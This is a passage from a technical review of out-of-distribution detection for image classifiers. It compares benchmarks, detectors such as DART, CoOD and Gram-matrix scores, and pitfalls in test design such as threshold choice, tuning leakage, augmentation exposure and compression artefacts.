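| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |

All ten models did much worse on the flagged pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the pairs flagged by both from 63.54% to 73.45%, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 91.95% to 78.13%. The models date from the GPT-4o era, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

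OODBench's labels depend on the failures of CLIP and BLIP-2, not those of the model under test. GPT-4o still answers 65% of the questions on the hardest pairs correctly, and a failure detector for GPT-4o would have to accept those answers. The choice of scoring models seems to matter little. When Lin and colleagues replaced them with two others for part of the data, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points. But OODBench measures only whether answers are right, not whether a model can recognise when it should decline to answer, and its images are ordinary photographs without added damage.

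### Rejecting only new classes

In full-spectrum detection, the detector decides whether an object belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on, and the classifier decides which one. A blurred dog is still a dog, so a detector for a classifier trained on dogs should accept the photograph. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons in OpenOOD v1.5. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. Second, systems usually withhold the label of a flagged image, so rejecting altered images would waste the classifier's ability to classify them.

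Zhang and colleagues count photographs with heavy static as in-distribution because the photographs' labels are on the list, but their formal definition would make them out-of-distribution. Under that definition, a new source is out-of-distribution if, for any share $\delta$ below 1, some region contains more than $\delta$ of the new source's images but practically none of the training source's. Photographs with heavy static meet that condition because the training source practically never produces them.

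To test it, Zhang and colleagues added altered images to the 45,000 clean ImageNet photographs that a detector should accept. The added images were 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The new-class images were the same as in the standard test, so any drop in AUROC comes from the added images. The "near" new classes are harder to detect than the "far" ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ResNet-50.

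| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

Most detectors lost more than ten points on the near classes. The loss on the altered images alone must be larger, because the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average over clean and altered images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so about 53% of the images to be accepted are altered. If $a$ is the AUROC on those images for the softmax score, then

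$$0.47 \times 76.02 + 0.53 \times a \approx 60.79$$

and $a$ is about 47%. Altered images of known classes thus scored slightly *lower* than near new classes more often than not. Corruptions supply only a fifth of the altered images, so most of this effect could come from renditions, which detectors also confused with new classes in the ImageNet-OOD experiments.

MOS, which trains the classifier with classes arranged in groups, lost the least, falling from 72.85% on the standard test to 66.17% on the full-spectrum test, where it overtook the softmax score. Training on more varied images also helped. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of differently altered copies of each picture, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near classes from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result in the comparison. It made almost no difference on far classes (83.04% and 83.06%).

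These scores don't count the classifier's mistakes on altered images of known classes. The standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 54.35% of the known-class images in the full-spectrum test, compared with 76.18% in the standard test. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the known-class images in the full-spectrum test, including the nearly half that the classifier mislabels. Supporters can answer that researchers should fix those mistakes by making the classifier more robust, and that rejecting more images only hides them. Researchers can reasonably treat detection and robustness as separate problems, but in a system already in use, the mistakes go uncaught unless something else checks the labels.

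### Tracking new classes through corruption

Fog that covers everything in front of a camera affects known and new classes alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* proposes a detector for this case, DART, which learns from the incoming images while the classifier stays unchanged. In each of several layers, DART keeps two prototypes, one average feature vector for known classes and one for new classes.

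For the first batch, DART uses the softmax score to split the images into two provisional groups and averages each group's features. In later batches, it measures each image's distance from the two prototypes, $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$, and computes

$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{known}}}{d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

An image at a distance of 3 from the known prototype and 6 from the new one scores $1 - 3/9 \approx 0.67$. DART splits the batch again by these scores, leaves out extreme images and moves each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average. The prototypes therefore follow the images when the weather changes. An image's final score is its average score over the layers.

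Because DART has no labels, its known and new prototypes can end up swapped. It checks for this at regular intervals by averaging the images with high softmax scores. If the known prototype is more than twice as far from this average as the new prototype, and points in a less similar direction, DART swaps them back.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports tests with 15 corruptions at severity 5 applied to ImageNet and five new-class datasets, using a convolutional network called RegNetY. These are average results in per cent:

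| Detector | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, corrupted | AUROC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 89.05 | 19.16 | 96.13 |
| ODIN | 80.01 | 59.31 | 81.86 |
| Softmax | 72.81 | 71.57 | 86.94 |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.77 | 95.58 | 75.87 |
| ViM | 30.28 | 97.30 | 87.60 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 26.25 | 97.83 | 80.57 |

The last three scores compare images with clean training data. When the images are corrupted, these scores rate known classes as less familiar than new ones in most pairs, so the clean data is a misleading reference. DART avoids this problem by comparing the corrupted images with one another.

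DART's advantage depends on which new classes it is tested on. Its AUROC is 99.4% on corrupted textures but only 66.6% on corrupted ImageNet-O, which is closest in source to the training set. A difference in the source of the photographs may therefore still make new images easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, another method, OODD, has a higher AUROC than DART (83.6% against 77.7%), although DART's FPR95 is slightly lower.

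DART's performance also depends on the mix of images in the stream. In the main tests, half of every batch showed new classes, which makes it easy to find two groups. DART reportedly still works when only 1% of the images are new, but it needs a special start-up procedure. When each batch mixed all five new-class datasets, its AUROC fell to 68.1%, because one average cannot represent such different images well.

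### Comparing parts instead of whole images

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for new classes by examining the parts of an object. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as a basket's body and handle. Their method, CoOD, uses CLIP to locate each part in the image, blurs everything else and checks whether what remains matches the part's name. For class $y$ with a set of parts $\mathcal{P}_y$, the first part of the score is

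$$\mathrm{CSS}_y(x) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y} P(p \mid x_{yp})$$

where $x_{yp}$ is the image with everything except part $p$ blurred. If the class has a probability of 0.8 and its three parts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. The method takes the highest value over all classes. It then adds a second score for the arrangement of the parts, which it compares with a small set of training images. A cup with its handle on the inside could pass the first check and fail the second.

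This approach suits full-spectrum detection because a sketch of a dog still has ears and legs in the usual places. In the hardest test, the known classes appeared only as altered images from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and a set of sketches, while the new classes were ordinary ImageNet photographs. This puts any detector that reacts to unusual appearance at a greater disadvantage than when both groups are altered. CoOD reached an AUROC of 79.6% and an FPR95 of 58.1%, compared with 66.3% and 80.0% for MCM, the CLIP-based softmax detector.

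The result was less clear on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. CoOD's AUROC was 93.6%, above MCM's 89.3% but below ODIN's 95.1%. Neither test used artificial noise or blur, so CoOD's advantage may not extend to images damaged in those ways. Heavy blur could make an object's parts impossible to find, and a scribble could hide one.

CoOD is also slow. It processes 1.5 images a second on a high-end graphics card, while MCM processes 89. A faster version, which skips the search for parts in the image, processes 85 images a second but scores only 68.3% on the hardest test, losing most of the improvement there.

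### Choosing a definition for a deployment

The cost of a wrong label compared with the cost of a rejection goes a long way towards settling the choice. If a person's check costs $c_r$ and a wrong label costs $c_e$, accepting an image with error probability $q$ is worthwhile when

$$q \, c_e < c_r$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a check by a person, the system should accept only images with less than a 5% chance of a wrong label. Rejecting images based on their chance of a wrong label is called failure detection, and it suits a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person, such as one that sorts documents or products.

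The same rule can justify rejecting every image with a certain type of damage. BROAD's vision transformer mislabelled about 24% of severely brightened photographs. If a detector can identify the brightening but not the wrong labels, rejecting all of these photographs is worthwhile when an error is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a check. A detector that was better at identifying wrong labels would keep many of the correct ones.

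Shift detection is the natural choice when someone can remove the cause of the shift. A clinic can wipe off the ink and take another photograph, and a factory can clean a lens. Shift detection also suits cases where the classifier must base its label on the right evidence.

Full-spectrum detection suits applications where a camera must keep working in poor conditions and a new class calls for a different response. Rain and darkness are normal in a wildlife survey, and its staff want to see an unlisted species without looking through every photograph of a deer in the rain. A self-driving car also cannot hand over control every time it rains, but it needs failure detection as well, because a wrong label can be as dangerous as an unknown obstacle.

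A detector can keep its scores separate instead of merging them into one number. A low image-quality score could trigger lens cleaning, a low probability of a correct label could send the image to a person, and a high novelty score could lead engineers to add a class.

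## How the design of a test changes its result

Two studies can use the same definition of what a detector should reject and still rank detectors differently. The threshold, the known images, the detector's settings, the network's training and the file format can change the result.

### A stricter threshold

The industrial dataset ICONIC-444 is large enough to measure FPR99, for which a detector must keep 99% of the good images. Krumpl and colleagues used it to define four food-sorting tasks, in which a classifier distinguishes 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 classes of undamaged food. They ran 22 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet18 and a small transformer. The unfamiliar images included other foods, non-food objects, photographs from public collections and 25 types of synthetic image. These are results for the synthetic images in per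 cent, averaged over tasks and networks:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 99.88 | 0.44 | 2.40 |
| ViM | 96.35 | 14.07 | 23.87 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.96 | 20.26 | 35.14 |
| OpenMax | 93.17 | 27.29 | 64.33 |
| Energy | 69.28 | 53.80 | 68.90 |
| Softmax | 77.65 | 62.36 | 79.69 |

The softmax score is more than eight points better than energy on AUROC but almost 11 points worse on FPR99. The FPR99 threshold depends on the 1% of good images with the lowest scores. In fine-grained tasks, these may be images that the classifier scores about equally for two similar classes. An image of a grain with logits of 4 for each of two wheat varieties has a softmax score of only 0.5, but its energy is 4.69, higher than the 4.17 of the sharp dog image in the earlier example. A few such grain images would lower the softmax threshold and let many synthetic images through.

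The effect of the stricter threshold also depends on the network. Averaged over all detectors, FPR99 was 14.5 points higher than FPR95 on ResNet18 and 19.0 points higher on the transformer.

### The Gram-matrix score

The winning detector comes from Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*. It checks whether features occur together in the way they usually do for the predicted class. For layer $l$, let $F_l$ be a matrix with one row per feature map and one column per position in the picture. The Gram matrix is

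$$G_l = F_l F_l^{\top}$$

To compute each entry, the detector multiplies two feature maps position by position and adds up the products. Maps with values (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3) give an entry of 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. The sum discards the positions, so the matrix describes texture better than shape. To give more weight to strong activations, the detector also computes versions in which it raises every value to a power $p$ of up to 10 before multiplying, then takes the $p$-th root of the sum.

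For every class, the detector stores the smallest and largest value that each entry took on the training images assigned to that class. When the classifier labels a new image "dog", the detector compares each entry $v$ with the range for dogs:

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

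If the range is 1 to 4, a value of 6 has a deviation of 0.5. The detector adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's sum by its average on held-out ordinary images, and adds the results. A larger total indicates a less familiar image, so the detection score is the negative of the total.

In a layer whose features are never negative, the formula adds at most 1 for an entry that falls below its range, but has no limit for an entry that exceeds it. Noise that adds texture can therefore produce a much larger total than blur that removes it.

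Sastry and Oore found that early layers were the most informative and that the score worked poorly when the new classes were close to the known ones. The ICONIC-444 results fit the second finding, since the Gram detector's average FPR99 is 54.59% on other foods and 2.40% on synthetic images.

### What the synthetic average hides

Most of the synthetic image types that Krumpl and colleagues describe are noise, plain colours, stripes, blobs or simple shapes. Only three start from real images. One shuffles the pixels, and another shuffles and smooths them. The third reorders the red, green and blue channels, and is the only one of the three that leaves the object's shape intact. In a plot of the network's features for the wheat task, the channel-swapped images lay closer to real wheat than most other synthetic types.

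Each type contributes 500 of the 12,500 synthetic images. An FPR99 of 2.40% means the detector accepted about 300 images, which could all come from one type and make up 60% of it. So the average is good evidence that the Gram detector would catch a dead camera or a scrambled transmission, but it is weak evidence of how well it would catch altered pictures that still show an object.

A separate experiment added Gaussian noise to the test images for the almond task. More noise generally made it harder to tell almonds from everything else. But the nearest-neighbour score separated almonds from non-food objects, public photographs and synthetic images better at the two strongest noise levels.

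### The images a detector must accept

On ICONIC-444, detectors that measure features directly, such as Gram, ViM and nearest neighbour, generally beat those that edit activations, such as ReAct and ASH, but the activation-editing detectors perform best on the ImageNet tests in OpenOOD.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal to the known images. Every object in ICONIC-444 falls past the same blue background, so the classes form compact groups in feature space. The distance between classes is about 3.67 times the spread within them for the 324-class food task, and about 1.31 times for ImageNet. An image halfway between two classes would therefore be about 1.8 times the within-class spread from each class in the food task, but only about 0.7 times in ImageNet, where its distance score could easily match that of an ordinary member of either class.

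ReAct also gains little from capping activations on ICONIC-444, where those for known and unfamiliar images largely overlap.

The two sets of measurements used different networks, a ResNet18 for food and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so the data may not explain the whole reversal. Researchers also developed many activation-editing methods on ImageNet, which gives those methods an advantage there. But the ranking of detectors also changed within ICONIC-444. On the 324-class task, activation-editing detectors began to overtake ViM, nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis, although the camera and network designs were the same as in the smaller tasks.

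De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found even larger reversals among zero-shot detectors, which need only a pretrained vision-language model and a list of class names. They ran seven detectors, some of which need extra data, with CLIP on 17 sets of known images. This table gives FPR95 in per cent for four detectors on five of the sets:

| Known images | MCM | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
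|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61 | 75 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98 | 61 | 0 | 38 |
| Line drawings (Quickdraw) | 97 | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 65 | 39 | 89 |

Mahalanobis has the lowest average FPR95, yet it is nearly useless on ImageNet. All seven detectors have an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set.

The explanation separates two kinds of evidence in the similarities $\ell_c$ between an image and the class names. The *level* is the highest similarity, and the *sharpness* is how far it stands above the average:

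$$\text{level} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c$$

An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has a level of 0.30 and a sharpness of 0.10. If a second image's similarities are each 0.10 lower, its level is 0.20 but its sharpness is still 0.10. The maximum logit is therefore lower for the second image, but MCM, a softmax score, is the same for both.

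Photographs of birds match the bird names strongly, so the absolute strength of the match identifies them well. Satellite images match no class name sharply, so MCM has almost no signal to use. NegLabel takes its extra words from WordNet, and it chose nearly the same words for CIFAR-100 and MNIST as for ImageNet. Those words improved results on ImageNet but worsened them on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

De la Jara and colleagues tested most of the known sets against the same pool of unfamiliar photographs, which isolates the effect of the known images. But the shared pool makes some tests easy, because satellite images differ from web photographs in far more than their classes. The researchers also left some overlapping classes in the pool. Their results are a reason for caution about carrying a ranking from one test to another, but they can't be used to rank methods for damaged photographs, because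 the tests included no noise or blur.

One remedy is to convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images and use the lowest of the three. An image at the 60th, 45th and 2nd percentiles scores 2. Over five tasks, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing level and sharpness with random numbers raised it to 54.1%, so the improvement does not come merely from adding more ways to reject an image.

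The team had developed the rule on smaller samples of the same five tasks. When they applied it unchanged to two other vision-language models, the averages still improved, but five of the ten individual results got worse.

### Settings chosen on familiar damage

Most detectors have settings, such as a layer, a number of neighbours or a ceiling for activations. Krumpl and colleagues searched a grid of 16 combinations of settings for ODIN and 77 for GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities. If researchers choose settings on one kind of damage and test on a similar kind, the detector will do better in the test than users can expect on other kinds of damage.

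In the BROAD results for ResNet-50, a Mahalanobis detector scores about two points of AUROC higher on photographs with Gaussian noise when it uses the first block instead of the last layer. An engineer who tested only on those photographs would choose the first block. It would probably also do well on other fine-grained noise, and a published average over several kinds of noise would look excellent. On blurred photographs, however, the first block does slightly worse than guessing and scores more than 22 points below the last layer.

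Early tests often tuned detectors on samples of the outliers they would be tested on. Sastry and Oore's main comparison tuned ODIN and a Mahalanobis detector on a random sample of the dataset they had to detect. Both did worse when tuned on adversarial examples instead. The Gram detector needed no unfamiliar images for tuning, so the main comparison favoured the other two.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warn that tests with only two datasets can give optimistic results. They instead use one dataset of known images, a second of unfamiliar images to set up the detector, and a third of different unfamiliar images to test it.

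For corrupted photographs, the third dataset needs different kinds of corruption as well as different files. ImageNet-C comes with extra corruptions for adjusting methods, but two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble the noise and defocus blur in the main set. A stricter test would choose settings on noise and blur, report results only on weather or overlays, then swap the groups and repeat.

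Choosing the best of many settings also inflates results by chance. If 77 settings all have a true AUROC of 70%, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate will average about 75%. Real settings give correlated results, so the inflation is usually smaller. Testing the chosen setting on fresh images removes it.

### What the network has already seen

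Many engineers train classifiers on randomly altered pictures, a practice called augmentation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how closely such alterations resemble the corruptions in a test. Classifiers did better on corruptions that resembled their training alterations. When the researchers chose corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, several augmentation methods that had worked well on ImageNet-C became much less effective.

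Training on web photographs can unintentionally give a network the same exposure. Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that are rare even on the web. Across nine models pretrained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27% on LAION-C, compared with about 10% on other common tests, including ImageNet-C. High accuracy on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with blur and noise rather than an ability to handle new kinds of distortion.

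Li and colleagues also changed a model's exposure to distortion directly, by further training a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet pictures. The model had already been pretrained on LAION and then trained on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on four of the distortions. "Vertical lines" redraws a picture as short strokes, and "glitched" shifts pieces of it sideways.

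| Distortion | All levels, before | All levels, after | Strongest level, before | Strongest level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 92.5 |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The strongest vertical lines had left enough information to identify nine pictures in ten, even though they had seemed almost impossible for this network.

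Factors other than exposure to web images also affect the scores. One vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored higher on all four of these distortions than a similarly sized one pretrained on LAION. On glitched pictures, for example, it scored 62.0% against 35.8%. The two models also differ in patch size and training method.

These experiments measured classification, but they also matter for detection because the softmax score is a weaker sign of noise in a network that classifies noisy images well. A paper that reports detecting "unfamiliar" corruptions therefore needs to list the alterations used in training, or its results cannot be compared with those for a network trained on clean photographs.

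Pretraining can also make detection look better. On the almond task, Krumpl and colleagues compared a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining lowered the softmax score's FPR95 on public photographs from 87.9% to 46.0%. The researchers warn that such results may be inflated because some of the photographs came from ImageNet's test set. But FPR95 fell even more on synthetic images, which ImageNet pretraining does not include, from 85.1% to 35.6%, so better general features probably account for much of the gain.

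The images a test treats as known can be less familiar to the model than the ones it is meant to detect. On the same task, CLIP classified only 34.7% of the almond products correctly, even after the team adjusted the text prompts. MCM's AUROC for the synthetic images was 9.6%, which means that when a synthetic image was paired with an almond image, MCM gave the synthetic one a higher familiarity score about nine times out of ten.

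### Traces of file processing

The way altered images are saved can also distinguish them from the originals. JPEG compression rounds each frequency coefficient in a small block of the picture to a multiple of a step size. Suppose the original file used a step of 10 for one coefficient, and a program draws a scribble on the picture and saves it with a step of 7. Apart from small rounding errors in the pixels, a coefficient of 20 becomes 21 and one of 30 becomes 28. These changes occur throughout the picture, even in blocks the scribble doesn't touch. A detector that separates the altered files from the originals may therefore be responding to the second save rather than the scribble.

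If only the altered images have been compressed a second time, a detector may respond to the compression instead of the alteration. The risk is greatest for faint or small alterations, because a scribble might cover 1% of a picture while a second compression affects nearly all of it. The same problem arises when the clean images are JPEG files and the altered ones are PNG files, or when different programs resize the two groups.

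The result also depends on whether the program corrupts an image before or after resizing it, so two papers can use the same nominal severity and test very different images. If the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after resizing, the standard deviation stays at 0.1. If it adds the noise to a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels and then averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels to reach 224 by 224, the standard deviation falls to 0.025. The same averaging turns a black line one pixel wide into a line with an opacity of about a quarter.

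Paired processing prevents most of these accidental differences. The program processes every original twice, once with the alteration and once with its strength set to zero. It decodes, resizes and saves both copies in the same way, so they differ only in the alteration. Researchers can then test whether the detector can separate the zero-strength copies from the untouched originals. An AUROC of 50% would mean that it does no better than chance, while 65% would mean that the processing alone is detectable.

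Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) took a related precaution with synthetic images. They gave them the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, so that a detector could not identify the synthetic images by format alone. This is weaker than true pairing, because most synthetic images have no original photograph to pair with.

### Unit tests with simple images

Software engineers use unit tests to check that a program handles simple cases correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues made similar tests for detectors, using 17 kinds of simple image, including plain colours, stripes and noise, with 400 images of each kind. They suggest that a detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

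The table gives FPR95 as a percentage. The ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the ConvNeXt was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The cosine score compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each class.

| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Random plain colours | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, softmax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ViT, ViM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
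| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, softmax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

On the ViT, the ViM detector accepts almost no images in random plain colours, but it accepts every plain white image. An average over many colours would hide this failure, which could matter when a camera is overexposed. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore report failed tests separately instead of averaging them with results on photographs.

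A score that does well on photographs can still fail unit tests. Relative Mahalanobis distance was one of the few scores that fairly consistently beat softmax on the hand-checked photographs of new classes. Yet it failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 networks, as did ViM and ordinary Mahalanobis. Conversely, the softmax score on the ViT passed all the unit tests in the table but did clearly worse than Mahalanobis on the photographs.

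A test on 400 completely black images can provide little more evidence than a test on one. The images differ only in size, so a detector will usually accept nearly all of them or none. A detector that passes can catch a completely black frame, such as one from a covered lens, but it may still miss a dark photograph of a dog. To test for that, researchers could darken a set of photographs in small steps until they are black, and record the brightness at which the detector begins to reject them and the brightness at which the classifier begins to fail.
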